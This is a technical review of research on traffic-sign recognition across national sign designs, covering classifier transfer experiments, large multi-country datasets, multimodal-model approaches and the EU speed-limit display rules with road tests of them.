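On familiar designs, the three sets scored within about 0.2 points of one another, and a statistical test found no significant difference. A test based on three repetitions could easily miss a small difference, but 0.2 points is tiny compared with losses of 15 to 23 points. Maletzky and colleagues infer that machines can learn any of the three designs equally well and that problems arise when the design changes after training. They advise authorities to keep choosing pictograms for human readers, and developers to retrain their classifiers when a design changes.

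The team was puzzled that the models transferred best between the German and current Austrian sets, because to a person the proposed Austrian pictograms look more like the German ones than the current Austrian pictograms do. Part of the reason may be that the German set contains a copy of the current Austrian pictogram warning of a wrong-way driver, which the team added because Germany has no such sign. One identical class out of 24 can add at most 4.2 points to the score. The gaps are larger, at 8.6 points for models tested on German signs and 4.7 points for models trained on them, so the copy can't be the whole explanation.

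### A few signs with most of the errors

Accuracy fell much more for some signs than for others. The German-trained models correctly classified 1.13% of the current Austrian "no lorries towing a trailer" signs, or about 17 of 1,500 images. They labelled 88% of these images "no lorries". The German pictogram shows a whole lorry with its trailer, while the current Austrian one shows only a small part of the lorry.

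In the same test, the four worst classes scored 1%, 36%, 42% and 57%. They made up a sixth of the images but produced about 61% of the errors. The other 20 classes averaged 91.6%, compared with 82% overall and the 98.85% that these models achieved on German signs, so a few redrawn signs caused most of the loss in accuracy, but not all of it.

Models trained on current Austrian signs had different problems with the proposed ones. They recognised the trailer ban in 11.9% of images and often mistook it for a ban on animal-drawn vehicles. They recognised the warning of cyclists crossing in 28.9%.

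The experiment counts all errors equally, though their consequences differ. If a lorry's software reads the trailer ban as "no lorries", a driver without a trailer gets a false warning. In a passenger car, neither sign matters. Mistaking "children" for "cyclists crossing" is also fairly harmless, because both signs call for caution.

### Heatmaps of the models' attention

To find out which details the models relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from a network's output through its layers to estimate how much each pixel contributed to that output. The team averaged the resulting heatmaps over all correctly classified test images of each sign.

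The models relied mainly on the pictograms, often on just part of one, and only sometimes on the border. For the wrong-way driver sign, they did not use the car at the top or most of the arrow, because the two cars at the bottom were enough to tell this sign from the other 23. The front of the lorry was important for recognising the German trailer ban, but the current Austrian version omits most of the lorry.

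The crossing signs suggest a similar explanation. In the current Austrian design, the zebra stripes are so thin that they disappear in a damaged image, and models trained on it relied on the person instead. The German and proposed designs have bolder stripes, and models trained on those designs used the stripes. A model that has learned to identify a crossing by the person may fail when the person is drawn differently, even if the stripes are clear.

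These explanations are plausible but unproven. The heatmaps show which pixels contributed to correct answers, not why the model got other images wrong. Somebody could test the explanation for the trailer ban by adding the rest of the lorry to the Austrian pictogram, changing nothing else, and seeing whether accuracy recovered. Maletzky and colleagues say that their hypotheses need further experiments.

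### Training on two or three designs

In an appendix, the team reports on models trained on more than one set of pictograms. Li-Wang models trained on both current sets scored 98.67% on Austrian signs and 98.71% on German ones. Adding the second country's signs lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points in Austria and even less in Germany, and it removed the large drop in accuracy that occurred when models trained on one country's signs were tested on the other's.

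Training on both Austrian and German signs helped much less with a design that was absent from the training data. The models trained on both scored 85.48% on the proposed Austrian pictograms, compared with 80.18% after training on current Austrian signs alone and 77.35% after training on German signs alone. The models trained on both labelled 93% of the proposed "children" signs "cyclists crossing" and half of the proposed motorcycle bans "no lorries". Once the team added the proposed set to the training data, the models scored at least 98.3% on all three sets of signs.

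The heatmaps of the jointly trained models looked almost the same as those of the single-design models. The team suggests that the jointly trained models use the same parts of a sign but have learned that different patterns there can have the same meaning. If so, a model can use the right part of a pictogram and still fail because it has learned only one version of the pictogram.

### Limits of the experiment

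The percentages are not error rates for cars on the road. The 24 classes exclude speed limit, stop and priority signs, which matter most to driver-assistance systems, and a sign banning animal-drawn vehicles counts as much as one banning overtaking.

The synthetic images are also less varied than you would expect from their number. The team reserved two of the 14 original signs for testing, one round and one triangular, and used the same two in all three repetitions. Every test image of a prohibition therefore came from a single photograph or its mirror image. Comparisons between the three sets are still fair because they used the same photographs, but other photographs might have given somewhat different figures. The team added no further rotation or perspective distortion. It also left out a kind of glare from reflective sheeting that makes the bright parts of a sign seem to spread over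 thin dark lines.

Each model received a neatly cropped sign, so the experiment didn't test detection. Maletzky and colleagues expected new pictograms to have little effect on detection because the frame stays the same.

Germany lacked four of the classes, including the wrong-way driver sign. The team assembled two others, a trailer ban and a weight limit for lorries, from parts of other German pictograms. For the fourth, "cyclists crossing", it used Germany's general warning of cyclists. German-trained models scored 36% on that class when tested on current Austrian signs, so one of the largest losses involves a German sign with a slightly different meaning. The class that did worst, the ban on lorries towing trailers, exists in both countries.

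The team acknowledges that carmakers usually train their classifiers on signs from many countries. The classifier in a car sold in both Austria and Germany has probably been trained on both designs. The single-design results are more relevant to a redesign, because classifiers in cars already on the road would not have been trained on the new pictograms. Developers could prepare by generating synthetic images of the new signs before they go up.

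### Tests with real photographs

Other researchers compared European countries using photographs of real signs. These tests are more realistic but less controlled, because the cameras, weather and number of images vary along with the pictograms.

Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*, used collections from Germany, Belgium and Croatia. They trained a network on one country's signs and tested it on photographs from the other two, using only classes that the countries share. They then repeated the test with networks trained on synthetic images, which they made from drawings of the signs in the first country's collection:

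| Training country | Own country, trained on photographs | Other two, trained on photographs | Other two, trained on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.64% | 97.18% | 98.30% |
| Belgium | 99.30% | 82.39% | 94.73% |
| Croatia | 99.71% | 90.24% | 95.41% |

The last two columns help separate the effect of the pictograms from that of the photographs. The synthetic Belgian images showed the same designs as the Belgian photographs, but training on them raised accuracy abroad by 12 points. Most of the Belgian network's loss abroad must therefore have come from its photographs, perhaps because they were few or varied little in lighting and quality.

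The study also found a design problem within one country, Belgium. Most of the networks misclassified six test images from one class, which showed variants of the sign that were missing from the training photographs. After the researchers added two drawings of those variants and retrained, the networks classified every image in that class correctly.

In a Croatian master's thesis, *Performanse konvolucijskih neuronskih mreža na prometnim znakovima zemalja Europe*, Mažar (2023) trained a network on signs from one of five countries, tested it on the other four, and found that the number of training images made a large difference. The photographs came from *Classification of Traffic Signs* (Gámez Serna and Ruichek, 2018), which assembled more than 80,000 images from six countries. The five countries had only eight classes in common, and in one of these, a speed limit, the Belgian signs showed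 a different number from the others.

Networks tested on their own country's signs scored about 99%. The German-trained network scored between 85% and 97% on other countries' signs, while the French-trained one scored only 60% on German signs, or 68% after Mažar added altered copies of its training images. French and German pictograms differ by the same amount whichever network is tested, so design alone can't explain why the German network did so much better. The German network was trained on 10,921 images and the French one on 294.

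A network's score on signs from the country it was trained on is also a poor guide to its performance on signs from other countries. Cortés, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of classifier training on synthetic data for cross-domain datasets*, trained the same type of network on photographs from Germany, Italy, Croatia, Belgium, China and Spain, and on two synthetic sets, one from a lorry-driving game and the other from official drawings of signs. The German-trained network had an average precision of 0.98 on its own test images, compared with 0.88 for the network trained on drawings. Across all the collections, however, both networks trained on synthetic images performed better than the German-trained one.

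### Later work

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and most of the networks were trained on one country or one design at a time. Synthetic images have since become a closer substitute for photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) provides synthetic images of 211 German sign classes. Classifiers trained on them scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on photographs of German signs than classifiers trained on photographs. This supports the idea of preparing a classifier for new pictograms before they appear on the road, although the test covered only German signs.

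*Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) describes a zero-shot alternative to retraining that finds a sign in a road image and compares it with official drawings from the country concerned. To add a country, a developer would need its drawings but no labelled photographs. The comparison is difficult because a small, blurred sign in a photograph looks quite different from a clean drawing.

Researchers have also moved from pairs of countries to much larger tests. In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained models on two collections at a time and tested them on eight others. Zhao and colleagues kept whole regions out of training for their worldwide benchmark, TS-1M. *TSCLIP* still found that conventional networks lose much of their accuracy in unfamiliar regions, so the problem in the Austrian-German experiment persisted.

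## Training on signs from many countries

In the Austrian-German experiment, networks trained on both countries' pictograms did almost as well in each country as networks trained only on that country's pictograms. A carmaker could extend this by training on signs from every country where its cars may drive. Volunteers upload street images from all over the world, so photographs are easier to get than labels, which require somebody to decide which of several thousand national designs count as the same sign.

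### Sampling the world's roads

*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes 100,000 images that volunteers uploaded to Mapillary. A random sample would have over-represented the places where volunteers are most active, so the team set a target for each continent. North America, Europe and Asia each got 20% of the images, South America and Oceania 15% each, and Africa, where sign photographs are otherwise scarce, 10%. A country's share within its continent depended on its population and on how many photographs were available. The selection program also covered urban and rural areas, favoured images that contained signs, and kept them far apart so that the same sign would rarely appear twice.

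Fifteen trained annotators worked through 52,453 of the images, discarding unusable photographs, drawing a box around every sign and then labelling the signs one by one. When a second annotator checked about 26,000 signs, only 0.5% of the boxes needed correcting, and the first annotator had missed 0.89% of the signs.

The other 47,547 images show the surroundings of the training photographs from different angles. A program calculated the camera positions, matched the signs between views and copied the labels from the training photographs to the new views.

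### From thousands of templates to 313 classes

Many countries publish no complete catalogue of their signs, so Ertler and colleagues had no list of classes to start from. They collected several thousand sign drawings, which they call templates, from Wikimedia Commons. For each photographed sign, an annotator picked the matching template. A small neural network listed the most similar templates first, and a text search helped when this ranking failed.

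The team then grouped some of the chosen templates into 313 classes. Two templates share a class only if they have the same meaning and look similar.

Most of the signs in the photographs ended up outside this list:

| Outcome for the 257,543 signs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 313 classes | 82,724 | 32% |
| Too small, blurred or hidden to identify | 85,122 | 33% |
| No template chosen | 23,468 | 9% |
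| Template outside the 313 classes | 21,897 | 9% |
| Direction signs, information signs and others | 44,332 | 17% |

The third and fourth rows add up to 45,365 signs, more than half the number that received a class. The team's recognition system labels signs without a class as "other sign". This is better than assigning them to the wrong class, but it still gives a car no information about what they mean.

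Training on signs from many countries can help a system recognize the signs of a single country. Researchers trained one system only on a Chinese collection and another on the worldwide Mapillary images first, then on the Chinese collection. The first system scored 89.9 out of 100 on a combined measure of finding and classifying Chinese signs, and the second scored 95.7.

### Labelling at a car-parts maker

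Bosch has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Kim and colleagues, a supplier may have to label more than ten million sign images a year, and Bosch's internal labels cover 72 countries. Annotators spend weeks learning the different national systems.

Bosch's labelling vocabulary sorts signs by their visible features and forms the basis of a searchable database called a knowledge graph. An annotator enters the features of a photographed sign, and the search returns matching signs from the country indicated by the photograph's GPS position. Shape and colour alone don't narrow the search much in the United States, where 42% of the federal signs in the database are white rectangles and 14% are yellow diamonds.

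If too many candidates remain, a neural network ranks them by comparing the photograph with the official drawings. The team trained this network on German signs and tested it on ten classes of American yellow-diamond signs, a design that doesn't occur in the German collection. It ranked the right drawing first for 73% of the photographs when given ten candidates and for 60% when given 30. The features that a person enters therefore make the network's ranking more accurate, as well as saving the person time.

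An annotator who finds no matching sign in the database picks the closest one, or a generic one, and reports the missing design. The database can then grow to include local designs that the official manuals omit.

Human labels also contain errors that matter more in some countries than in others. A few of the online workers who described the drawings confused yellow with orange, possibly because of their screens. American road signs use yellow for ordinary warnings and orange for roadworks.

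### What disappears in a merged class

For *TSCLIP*, Zhao and colleagues combined ten existing collections, nine from single countries and one from Mapillary. The collections classified signs differently, so the team kept only 46 common classes, with about 191,000 images. No collection covers all 46. The Russian one covers 44, the German one 31, and the American one only 27, although it has 175 classes of its own. The test leaves out signs found in only one country, which a system trained on another country's signs is especially likely to get wrong.

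Merging can be harmless. The "stop" class includes signs in several languages, but a car should stop at all of them.

Adding a South African photograph to the "no overtaking" class would put two different rules under one label. The South African disc looks much like the Russian one, but its ban lasts 500 metres, while the Russian ban normally ends at the next intersection. Mapillary's stricter rule wouldn't separate them either, because the two discs look alike and both forbid overtaking.

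A merged class can also hide failures on its rarer designs, since its score depends mostly on the common ones.

### A million images and 454 classes

Much of the same team later built TS-1M, the largest collection of this kind so far. Zhao and colleagues gathered about 975,000 images from published collections, including Mapillary's, and from dataset-sharing sites, government portals and elsewhere on the Internet. They added about 293,000 altered copies, with changes such as rotation, blur or different brightness, for a total of 1,267,558 images. They kept each copy in the same set, training or test, as its original, so no model was tested on an altered version of an image it had trained on.

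TS-1M's 454 classes consist of 111 restrictions, 91 prohibitions, 124 warnings, 127 guidance signs and one class for everything else. The team compared drawings and meanings, then merged classes with equivalent meanings. It kept signs apart if they differed in number, direction, type of vehicle or function. Speed limits of 30 and 40 therefore have separate classes, as do "no parking" and "no stopping or standing". The criteria don't include frame or background colour, so TS-1M tends to merge national designs that would have separate classes in Mapillary.

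The team reviewed the definitions of all 454 classes by hand, but not the million or so individual labels, so mistakes in the original collections could remain. The paper's table of sources lists a "British" collection, but the matching entry in the reference list is for signs from British Columbia, in Canada.

### Matching pictures with words

Zhao and colleagues compared 19 models on TS-1M. Their baseline, ResNet50, is a conventional image classifier with one output for each class. It represents "no overtaking" as an arbitrary class number and has to learn from labelled photographs which signs belong to that class.

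CLIP also uses the words. Its developers trained it on a large set of images and captions from the Internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, and another part does the same for a text. Training pushes matching images and texts towards similar vectors. To classify a sign, CLIP computes the similarity between the image vector **z** and the text vector **t** of every class name:

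sim(**z**, **t**) = (**z** · **t**) / (|**z**| |**t**|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the image of a sign gives (3, 4), the text "a photo of a no overtaking" gives (4, 3) and "a photo of a no entry" gives (5, 0), the image's similarities to the two texts are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.60, so CLIP labels the sign "no overtaking".

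CLIP needs further training on signs to be accurate, although in principle adding a class only requires typing its name. The team trained it for 20 passes through the TS-1M training images. On the ordinary test, which uses images from the same sources as the training set, ResNet50 scored 92.6% and CLIP 95.3%.

CLIP's lead was larger on difficult signs. In classes with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images, ResNet50 scored 83.8% and CLIP 92.9%. On images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, typical of distant signs, ResNet50 scored 87.7% and CLIP 93.1%. The result for rare classes is directly relevant to recognizing foreign signs, because many designs peculiar to one country are rare in a worldwide collection.

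### Leaving a region out

To test the models on an unfamiliar region, Zhao and colleagues chose ten existing collections as targets and trained every model afresh for each one. For nine targets, they removed the target collection and all images of the same region from every other source. In the supplement's notation, the training set for target *t* is

D<sup>(−t)</sup> = D \ (S<sub>t</sub> ∪ R<sub>t</sub>),

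where D is the full training set, S<sub>t</sub> contains the images from the target collection and R<sub>t</sub> those from its region. The altered copies of these images went too. For the American target, this means that US photographs from other collections were also excluded. The tenth target, Mapillary, covers the whole world, so the team removed only Mapillary's own images.

| Test | ResNet50 | CLIP |
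|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 92.60% | 95.33% |
| Average of ten held-out targets | 89.00% | 93.51% |
| Germany | 94.88% | 94.32% |
| Poland | 84.61% | 97.19% |
| United States | 90.72% | 95.45% |
| Mapillary | 85.03% | 90.58% |

The drops of 3.6 points for ResNet50 and 1.8 for CLIP don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar national designs, because the test images changed along with the training images. The German collection has only 43 classes, and ResNet50 did better on it with no German training images than on the ordinary test, probably because the German test is easier. The average is also weighted by the number of images, so the largest targets count most.

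A cleaner experiment would train one model with German images and another without them, then test both on the same German photographs. The paper's tables don't include this comparison. The differences between models are more informative, because all the models were evaluated on the same tests. CLIP's lead over ResNet50 grew from 2.7 points on the ordinary test to 4.5 on the held-out targets, and CLIP had the best score on all ten targets except Germany.

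Some of that advantage may come from CLIP's earlier training. The team removed each region from the sign training, but CLIP had already been trained on Internet images, which could well include Polish or American road signs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in pretraining, design and adaptation, so their results don't prove that matching images with text causes the advantage.

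Poland has the most striking result of the three countries, with a gap of almost 13 points between the models. Polish warning signs have yellow backgrounds, so a network trained mostly on white ones might make more errors on them. Without separate scores for warning signs, this is only a guess.

### How foreign were the American signs?

ResNet50's 91% on American signs is surprisingly high. In the *TSCLIP* experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Chinese and Slovenian signs, and it labelled only 21% of American images correctly. Their own version of CLIP labelled 54% correctly. The 91% and 21% results come from the same collection of American images, but not necessarily from the same images within it.

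Training on many countries probably explains much of the improvement. For example, the TS-1M training set contains yellow diamonds from outside the United States, while European signs include few. The supplement doesn't define how large a region is, so Canadian signs may also have stayed in the training set when the American ones were removed. Canada's white rectangles and yellow diamonds would prepare a model well for recognizing American signs.

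Neither the paper nor its supplement explains what happened to classes that occur only in the held-out region. A conventional network such as ResNet50 would have had no training images for such a class and would almost always have got it wrong. The best conventional network, ConvNeXt, scored 95.2% on the American target, so these classes can have made up only about 5% of the test images, a small share for a country that uses so many word signs. The team may have left out signs found only in America, or those signs may be rare on the road or share a class with foreign signs. In any case, the American score mostly measures performance on signs that have a counterpart elsewhere.

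The *TSCLIP* results also show how much the choice of training countries matters. Trained on China and Slovenia, ResNet50 averaged 52% on the eight other sources. Trained on Russia and the United States, it averaged 65%. The team's version of CLIP averaged 77% and 81%. After each pass through the training images, the team mixed the newly trained model with the original one:

θ<sub>new</sub> = β θ<sub>original</sub> + (1 − β) θ<sub>trained</sub>

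Here θ stands for the model's internal weights, and β is the share taken from the original model, a share that shrinks as training goes on. The aim is to learn about signs without losing the general knowledge that helps with unfamiliar ones. This method scored one to three points higher than an earlier one that mixes the two models only once, at the end. Most of the gain over ResNet50 came from using CLIP rather than from the mixing method.

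### Recognition without sign training

Because CLIP matches images with text, it might recognize road signs without being trained on them. Zhao and colleagues tested this zero-shot approach with CLIP and two other models that combine images and language, BLIP and LLaVA. They first gave the models only the names of the 454 sign classes, then added a description of the scene in which each sign usually appears and the rule it imposes.

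| Model | Zero-shot, names only | Zero-shot, names and descriptions | Trained and tested with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6% | 9.7% | 95.8% |
| LLaVA | 10.6% | 17.2% | 97.0% |
| BLIP | 14.3% | 17.5% | 94.8% |

The models do better than random guessing, which would be right 0.2% of the time, but they are far too inaccurate for driving. Even with the 46 classes of *TSCLIP*, a shorter list, CLIP without fine-tuning averaged only about 20% accuracy.

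One likely reason is that a class name usually gives the sign's rule rather than what the sign looks like. The words "no overtaking", for example, don't mention a red car beside a black one. The added rules have the same weakness, since they explain what a driver must do but barely describe the sign.

Descriptions can even lower accuracy. The team trained a version of CLIP with class names alone, and it scored 95.5%, but its accuracy fell to 67.4% when the team added the scenes and rules at the test stage. A developer who rewrites the descriptions for a new country should therefore retest the model, even if the new wording is more accurate.

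### Supplying the official drawings

Another approach, used in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (CdMT), is to give a country's official sign drawings to a general multimodal model, which accepts both images and text. The model first writes a short description of each drawing's shape, colours and composition. It also writes down the differences between pairs of signs that experts consider easy to confuse. When a sign appears in a road image, the model describes the surroundings and suggests ten possible answers. It then chooses one of the ten by comparing the cropped sign with the stored descriptions.

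| Collection | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with CdMT |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 89% | 93% |
| Belgium | 83% | 88% |
| China | 74% | 97% |
| Sapporo, Japan | 57% | 89% |
| Yokohama, Japan | 49% | 85% |

The descriptions of the drawings contributed the most. On their own they raised the Yokohama score from 49% to 82%.

The size of the gain on Japanese signs needs careful interpretation, because part of it comes from learning the researchers' class names, such as "crosswalk A", "crosswalk B" and "no turns 3". A model could not work out which crossing sign is "A" from knowledge of Japanese roads. Any practical system would have to be given these names anyway.

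GPT-4o may also have seen the German, Belgian and Chinese images in training, since they are public, and memorised them. The researchers reply that CdMT also works on the two Japanese collections, which are private. This is good evidence that the drawings help, but memorisation may still have contributed to GPT-4o's 89% on German signs.

The tests used random subsets of the three public collections, and the photos in all five collections were taken in sunny weather. With GPT-4o, CdMT took 1.2 seconds per sign, and a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time. The version of CLIP trained on TS-1M classified 294 images a second on a desktop graphics card.

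*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the 303 regulatory signs in Ohio's manual. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describes the photographed sign, and a search program finds the five most similar descriptions in a database made from the official drawings. A language model then picks one of the five. The system correctly identified 95.6% of the drawings. On 181 signs photographed from a car, it was right 82.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The correct sign was among the five candidates in 96.5% of cases, so most of the errors came from the final choice.

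Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of GPT-5 each identified fewer than 10% of the 303 drawings correctly when asked directly. That seems very poor for clean drawings, most of which contain readable words. The full system answers with official codes, such as R2-1 for a speed limit. If the two models also had to answer with codes, they may have recognized many of the signs without producing the right codes.

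The database entries replace variable details with placeholders, so "50" on a speed limit sign becomes "a two-digit number". This lets one entry cover every speed limit, but identifying the sign as R2-1 doesn't give the car the limit itself.

A developer could also use the search to reject signs that aren't in the manual by setting a maximum distance from the nearest database entry. Warnings and advertisements tended to lie farther from their nearest entry than regulatory signs did. But the whole process took four seconds on average and once took 32. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for work such as checking road inventories, not for use in a moving car.

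Both methods would suit southern Africa, where the drawings are public and the photographs are scarce, although neither team tested them there.

### Tests of newer multimodal models

How well a general model seems to understand signs depends heavily on the form of the test. In *DriveQA* (2025), which resembles a driving-theory exam, GPT-4o identified about 94% of sign types. Each question offered four answers, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. This is much easier than choosing among 454 classes, and a car has to recognize signs without being given a few options to choose from.

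*SignReasoner* (2026) tested models on complex signs without specially training them first. The best, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0% of the signs correctly. A version about a tenth of its size described 54.1% correctly, so even larger models may do better.

A model can recognise the country and still use the wrong national sign design. In a case study from *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which covers six countries, InternVL3 answered a question about school warning signs in Japan, Britain, India and China. It identified each country from clues such as auto-rickshaws and Chinese number plates, but assumed the sign was a yellow diamond in all four, which was correct only for Japan. This is a single example, but it suggests that giving a model the car's location won't be enough unless the model also has that country's rules and drawings.

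These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Higher scores on the same tests would still leave some abilities untested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that most tests of image-and-language models use clean, fully visible signs and assume that the lane a sign applies to is already known.

### Beyond the cropped image

TS-1M has a similar limit, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Each test image is already cropped to a sign, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find signs or avoid mistaking billboards for them. Even the white rectangular American signs that an earlier detector failed on are already cropped. The test also leaves out tracking across frames.

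A cropped image may also leave out details that determine which rule applies, such as a panel below the sign, the sign's position over a lane, or a zone sign two streets back.

The team tested the models on a real road, a 1.4 km route through a university campus in China. CLIP classified 34 signs, LLaVA wrote a rule for each one, and the team used the car's sensors to place the signs on a three-dimensional map. The paper gives no accuracy score for this test, but some of the rules are clearly incomplete or inconsistent. Two of the parking signs tell drivers to park with the front of the car facing out (车头朝外), but LLaVA wrote only that parking was permitted. Among the signs that CLIP classified as "emergency station", LLaVA wrote for one that drivers should yield to nearby people and vehicles, and for two others that stopping or parking was restricted.

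## Europe's speed-limit display requirement and road tests of it

Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has had to determine the speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the car back. The obligation comes from Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general law on vehicle safety. The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since 6 July 2022, at first only to newly approved models. The consolidated text of September 2023 includes one amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2023).

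The EU rules, unlike benchmarks such as TS-1M, base a car's score on the speed limit it determines, whether from a camera, a map or both. According to the regulation, the most reliable option is a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map.

### What the car has to do

The display has to show the limit at least whenever the car is exceeding it. The car may then flash the display and sound a tone, or it may make the accelerator pedal push back or vibrate. The tone starts after three to six seconds of speeding, sooner if the car is further over the limit, and may last at most five seconds. A car that limits its own speed has to let the driver override it by pressing harder on the accelerator. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on when they next start the car.

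If the software needs to know which country the car is in, it can detect this automatically or let the driver choose from a menu. A driver who crosses from Germany into Denmark and forgets to change the country in the menu could see a limit of 100 km/h instead of 80 on leaving a Danish town.

### The catalogue of national signs

An annex to the regulation lists the speed-limit signs of each member state and the number that the system should produce for each one. These are some of the entries for passenger cars, in km/h:

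| Country | Town begins | Town ends | Motorway begins | Residential area begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50 | 90 | 120 | 20 |
| Denmark | 50 | 80 | 130 | 15 |
| Finland | 50 | 80 | Sign sets no limit | 20 |
| Germany | 50 | 100 | No general limit | 5 |
| Netherlands | 50 | 80 | 130 | 15 |
| Poland | 50 | 90 | 140 | 20 |
| Sweden | Sign sets no limit | Sign sets no limit | Sign sets no limit | 5 |

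Some speed limits are implicit. In Sweden the software has to ignore the town sign, which a system built for Germany would treat as the start of a 50 km/h limit. German and Swedish law set a limit of "walking speed" in residential areas without giving a number, and the annex uses 5 km/h.

The catalogue also covers ordinary speed discs, crossed-out numbers, electronic signs, and zone signs with their end signs. For most signs that end a limit, the expected answer is the national limit for that type of road. A car leaving a 30 km/h zone must therefore determine whether it is in town or on a country road.

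Some countries have several versions of the same sign. The Netherlands has an old and a new design for most of its round speed-limit signs, Czechia has town signs in minority languages, and Finland allows yellow or white digits on electronic signs.

In a few cases, the expected answer in the approval test isn't the legal limit. The expected answer for a Belgian town sign is 50 km/h, although the usual limit in Brussels is 30, because the European Commission lets a system that can't distinguish regions use the more common limit. The expected answer for a Dutch 100 km/h sign that applies only at certain hours is 130, though a system that takes the time into account may show 100. During those hours, a system that ignores the time would show a limit 30 km/h too high, and the test would count it as correct.

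The September 2023 text also gives 80 km/h for Ireland's striped rural disc, whose meaning changed to 60 km/h in February 2025. Unless the Commission has since updated the entry, a car that shows 80 at that sign still matches the catalogue. The Danish entries also appear to contain a mistake, because they give lorries a limit of 80 km/h at a fixed 120 km/h disc but 120 km/h at the electronic version of the same disc.

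### Supplementary plates and other conditions

Some speed limits depend on the weather, the time of day or year, the driver's experience, or whether the car is towing a trailer. The rules don't require the system to account for these conditions, but if it can't, it should assume the most common case.

The examiners on the approval drive can also decide, case by case, to leave signs out of the score if they give ambiguous or additional information about vehicle types, weights, hours, weather or neighbouring lanes. A car could therefore treat a 60 km/h limit for lorries as its own without losing points. The examiners also leave out signs that are missing, turned the wrong way or partly hidden.

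If the system can't determine a limit for one of these reasons, the car has to show the driver a special signal. It may add an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside the number.

### Three approval tests

One test checks whether the car can read signs that its map doesn't contain. The testing body chooses at least three different signs with numbers, including electronic ones, and puts them up along a road or test track. The display has to show the right number no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. In that time a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. A car can't pass using only a stored map, so it needs a camera or live information from other vehicles.

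Another test uses at least three signs that show no number or a crossed-out number, and the car may rely on its map for these. In both tests, the signs must be undamaged, uncovered and in view for at least a second, and there must be no blinding sunlight or bad weather.

For the other signs in the catalogue, the manufacturer can show compliance with documents. It must identify difficult situations in the member states and explain how the system deals with them, but the rules don't require a test drive in each country. A system could therefore be approved for the whole EU without an examiner seeing how it handles a Finnish town sign or a Dutch zone sign.

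The remaining test is a drive of 400 km on public roads, which may all be in one country. The manufacturer and the authorities agree on the route in advance. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of it, and the car has to cover at least 15% of the distance in the dark. The score is the share of the distance over which the system has the correct limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

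To pass, the car must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. A limit counts as correct if it matches either the catalogue or the law. The size of an error makes no difference, so a display 10 km/h too low counts the same as one 50 km/h too high.

### How much wrong display can pass

On a 400 km drive, a car can show the wrong limit for 40 km and still pass:

400 km × (1 − 0.90) = 40 km.

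All 40 km of errors could be in towns. If half the route were urban, the 80% rule would allow errors on a fifth of those 200 km, which is also 40 km. At an average of 30 km/h, the driver would see a wrong limit for 80 minutes. If only 100 km were urban, the display could be wrong on at most 20 km of it, and the rest of the route could contain another 20 km of errors.

Because examiners exclude some roads, a car can pass even if its display is wrong for more than 10% of the drive. Suppose they exclude 50 km of a 400 km drive because of plates and hidden signs. The display must then be right for 90% of the other 350 km, which allows 35 km of errors. In the extreme case, where it is also wrong on all the excluded roads, the driver would see a wrong limit for 85 km, or 21% of the drive. A manufacturer can ask for correct readings on excluded roads to count, but wrong readings there don't count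 against the car.

### Thatcham's tests in Britain

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that also rates cars for insurers, published its own road tests of three cars. The drives covered more than 4,500 miles in three weeks, according to Hyde (2026, *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*). Thatcham scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and by the share of speed-limit changes the car displayed correctly. It ignored delays of up to two seconds.

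| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Equivalent error on a 400 km drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 35 km |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | Just over 8 km |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 6 km |

The MG was wrong at about one in four speed-limit changes, but over less than a tenth of the distance, so the headline of Hyde's article is inaccurate in giving the failure rate as 25% of the time.

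The difference between the two scores suggests that most errors covered short distances. If every wrong limit stayed on the display until the next change, the affected stretches were about a third of the average length in the MG (8.7/25.7) and a sixth in the BMW (1.61/9.7). The cars may instead have corrected some errors partway along. Limits change most often in and around towns, so many of the errors probably occurred there.

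The MG's 91.3% is just above the EU threshold, but it doesn't show whether the car would pass the approval test, which must take place inside the EU and excludes many difficult signs. According to Brake's *Letter to Secretary of State for Transport Heidi Alexander MP*, Northern Ireland was introducing the EU rules but Great Britain had not yet adopted them. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* are therefore too broad in describing the systems as compulsory in the United Kingdom. The consumer organisation Which? says most British cars nevertheless use software designed for both markets.

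All three cars also displayed limits that aren't legal in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such a reading could cause harsh braking or acceleration if the car's cruise control follows the displayed limit. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposes discarding any number that isn't a recognised limit in that country.

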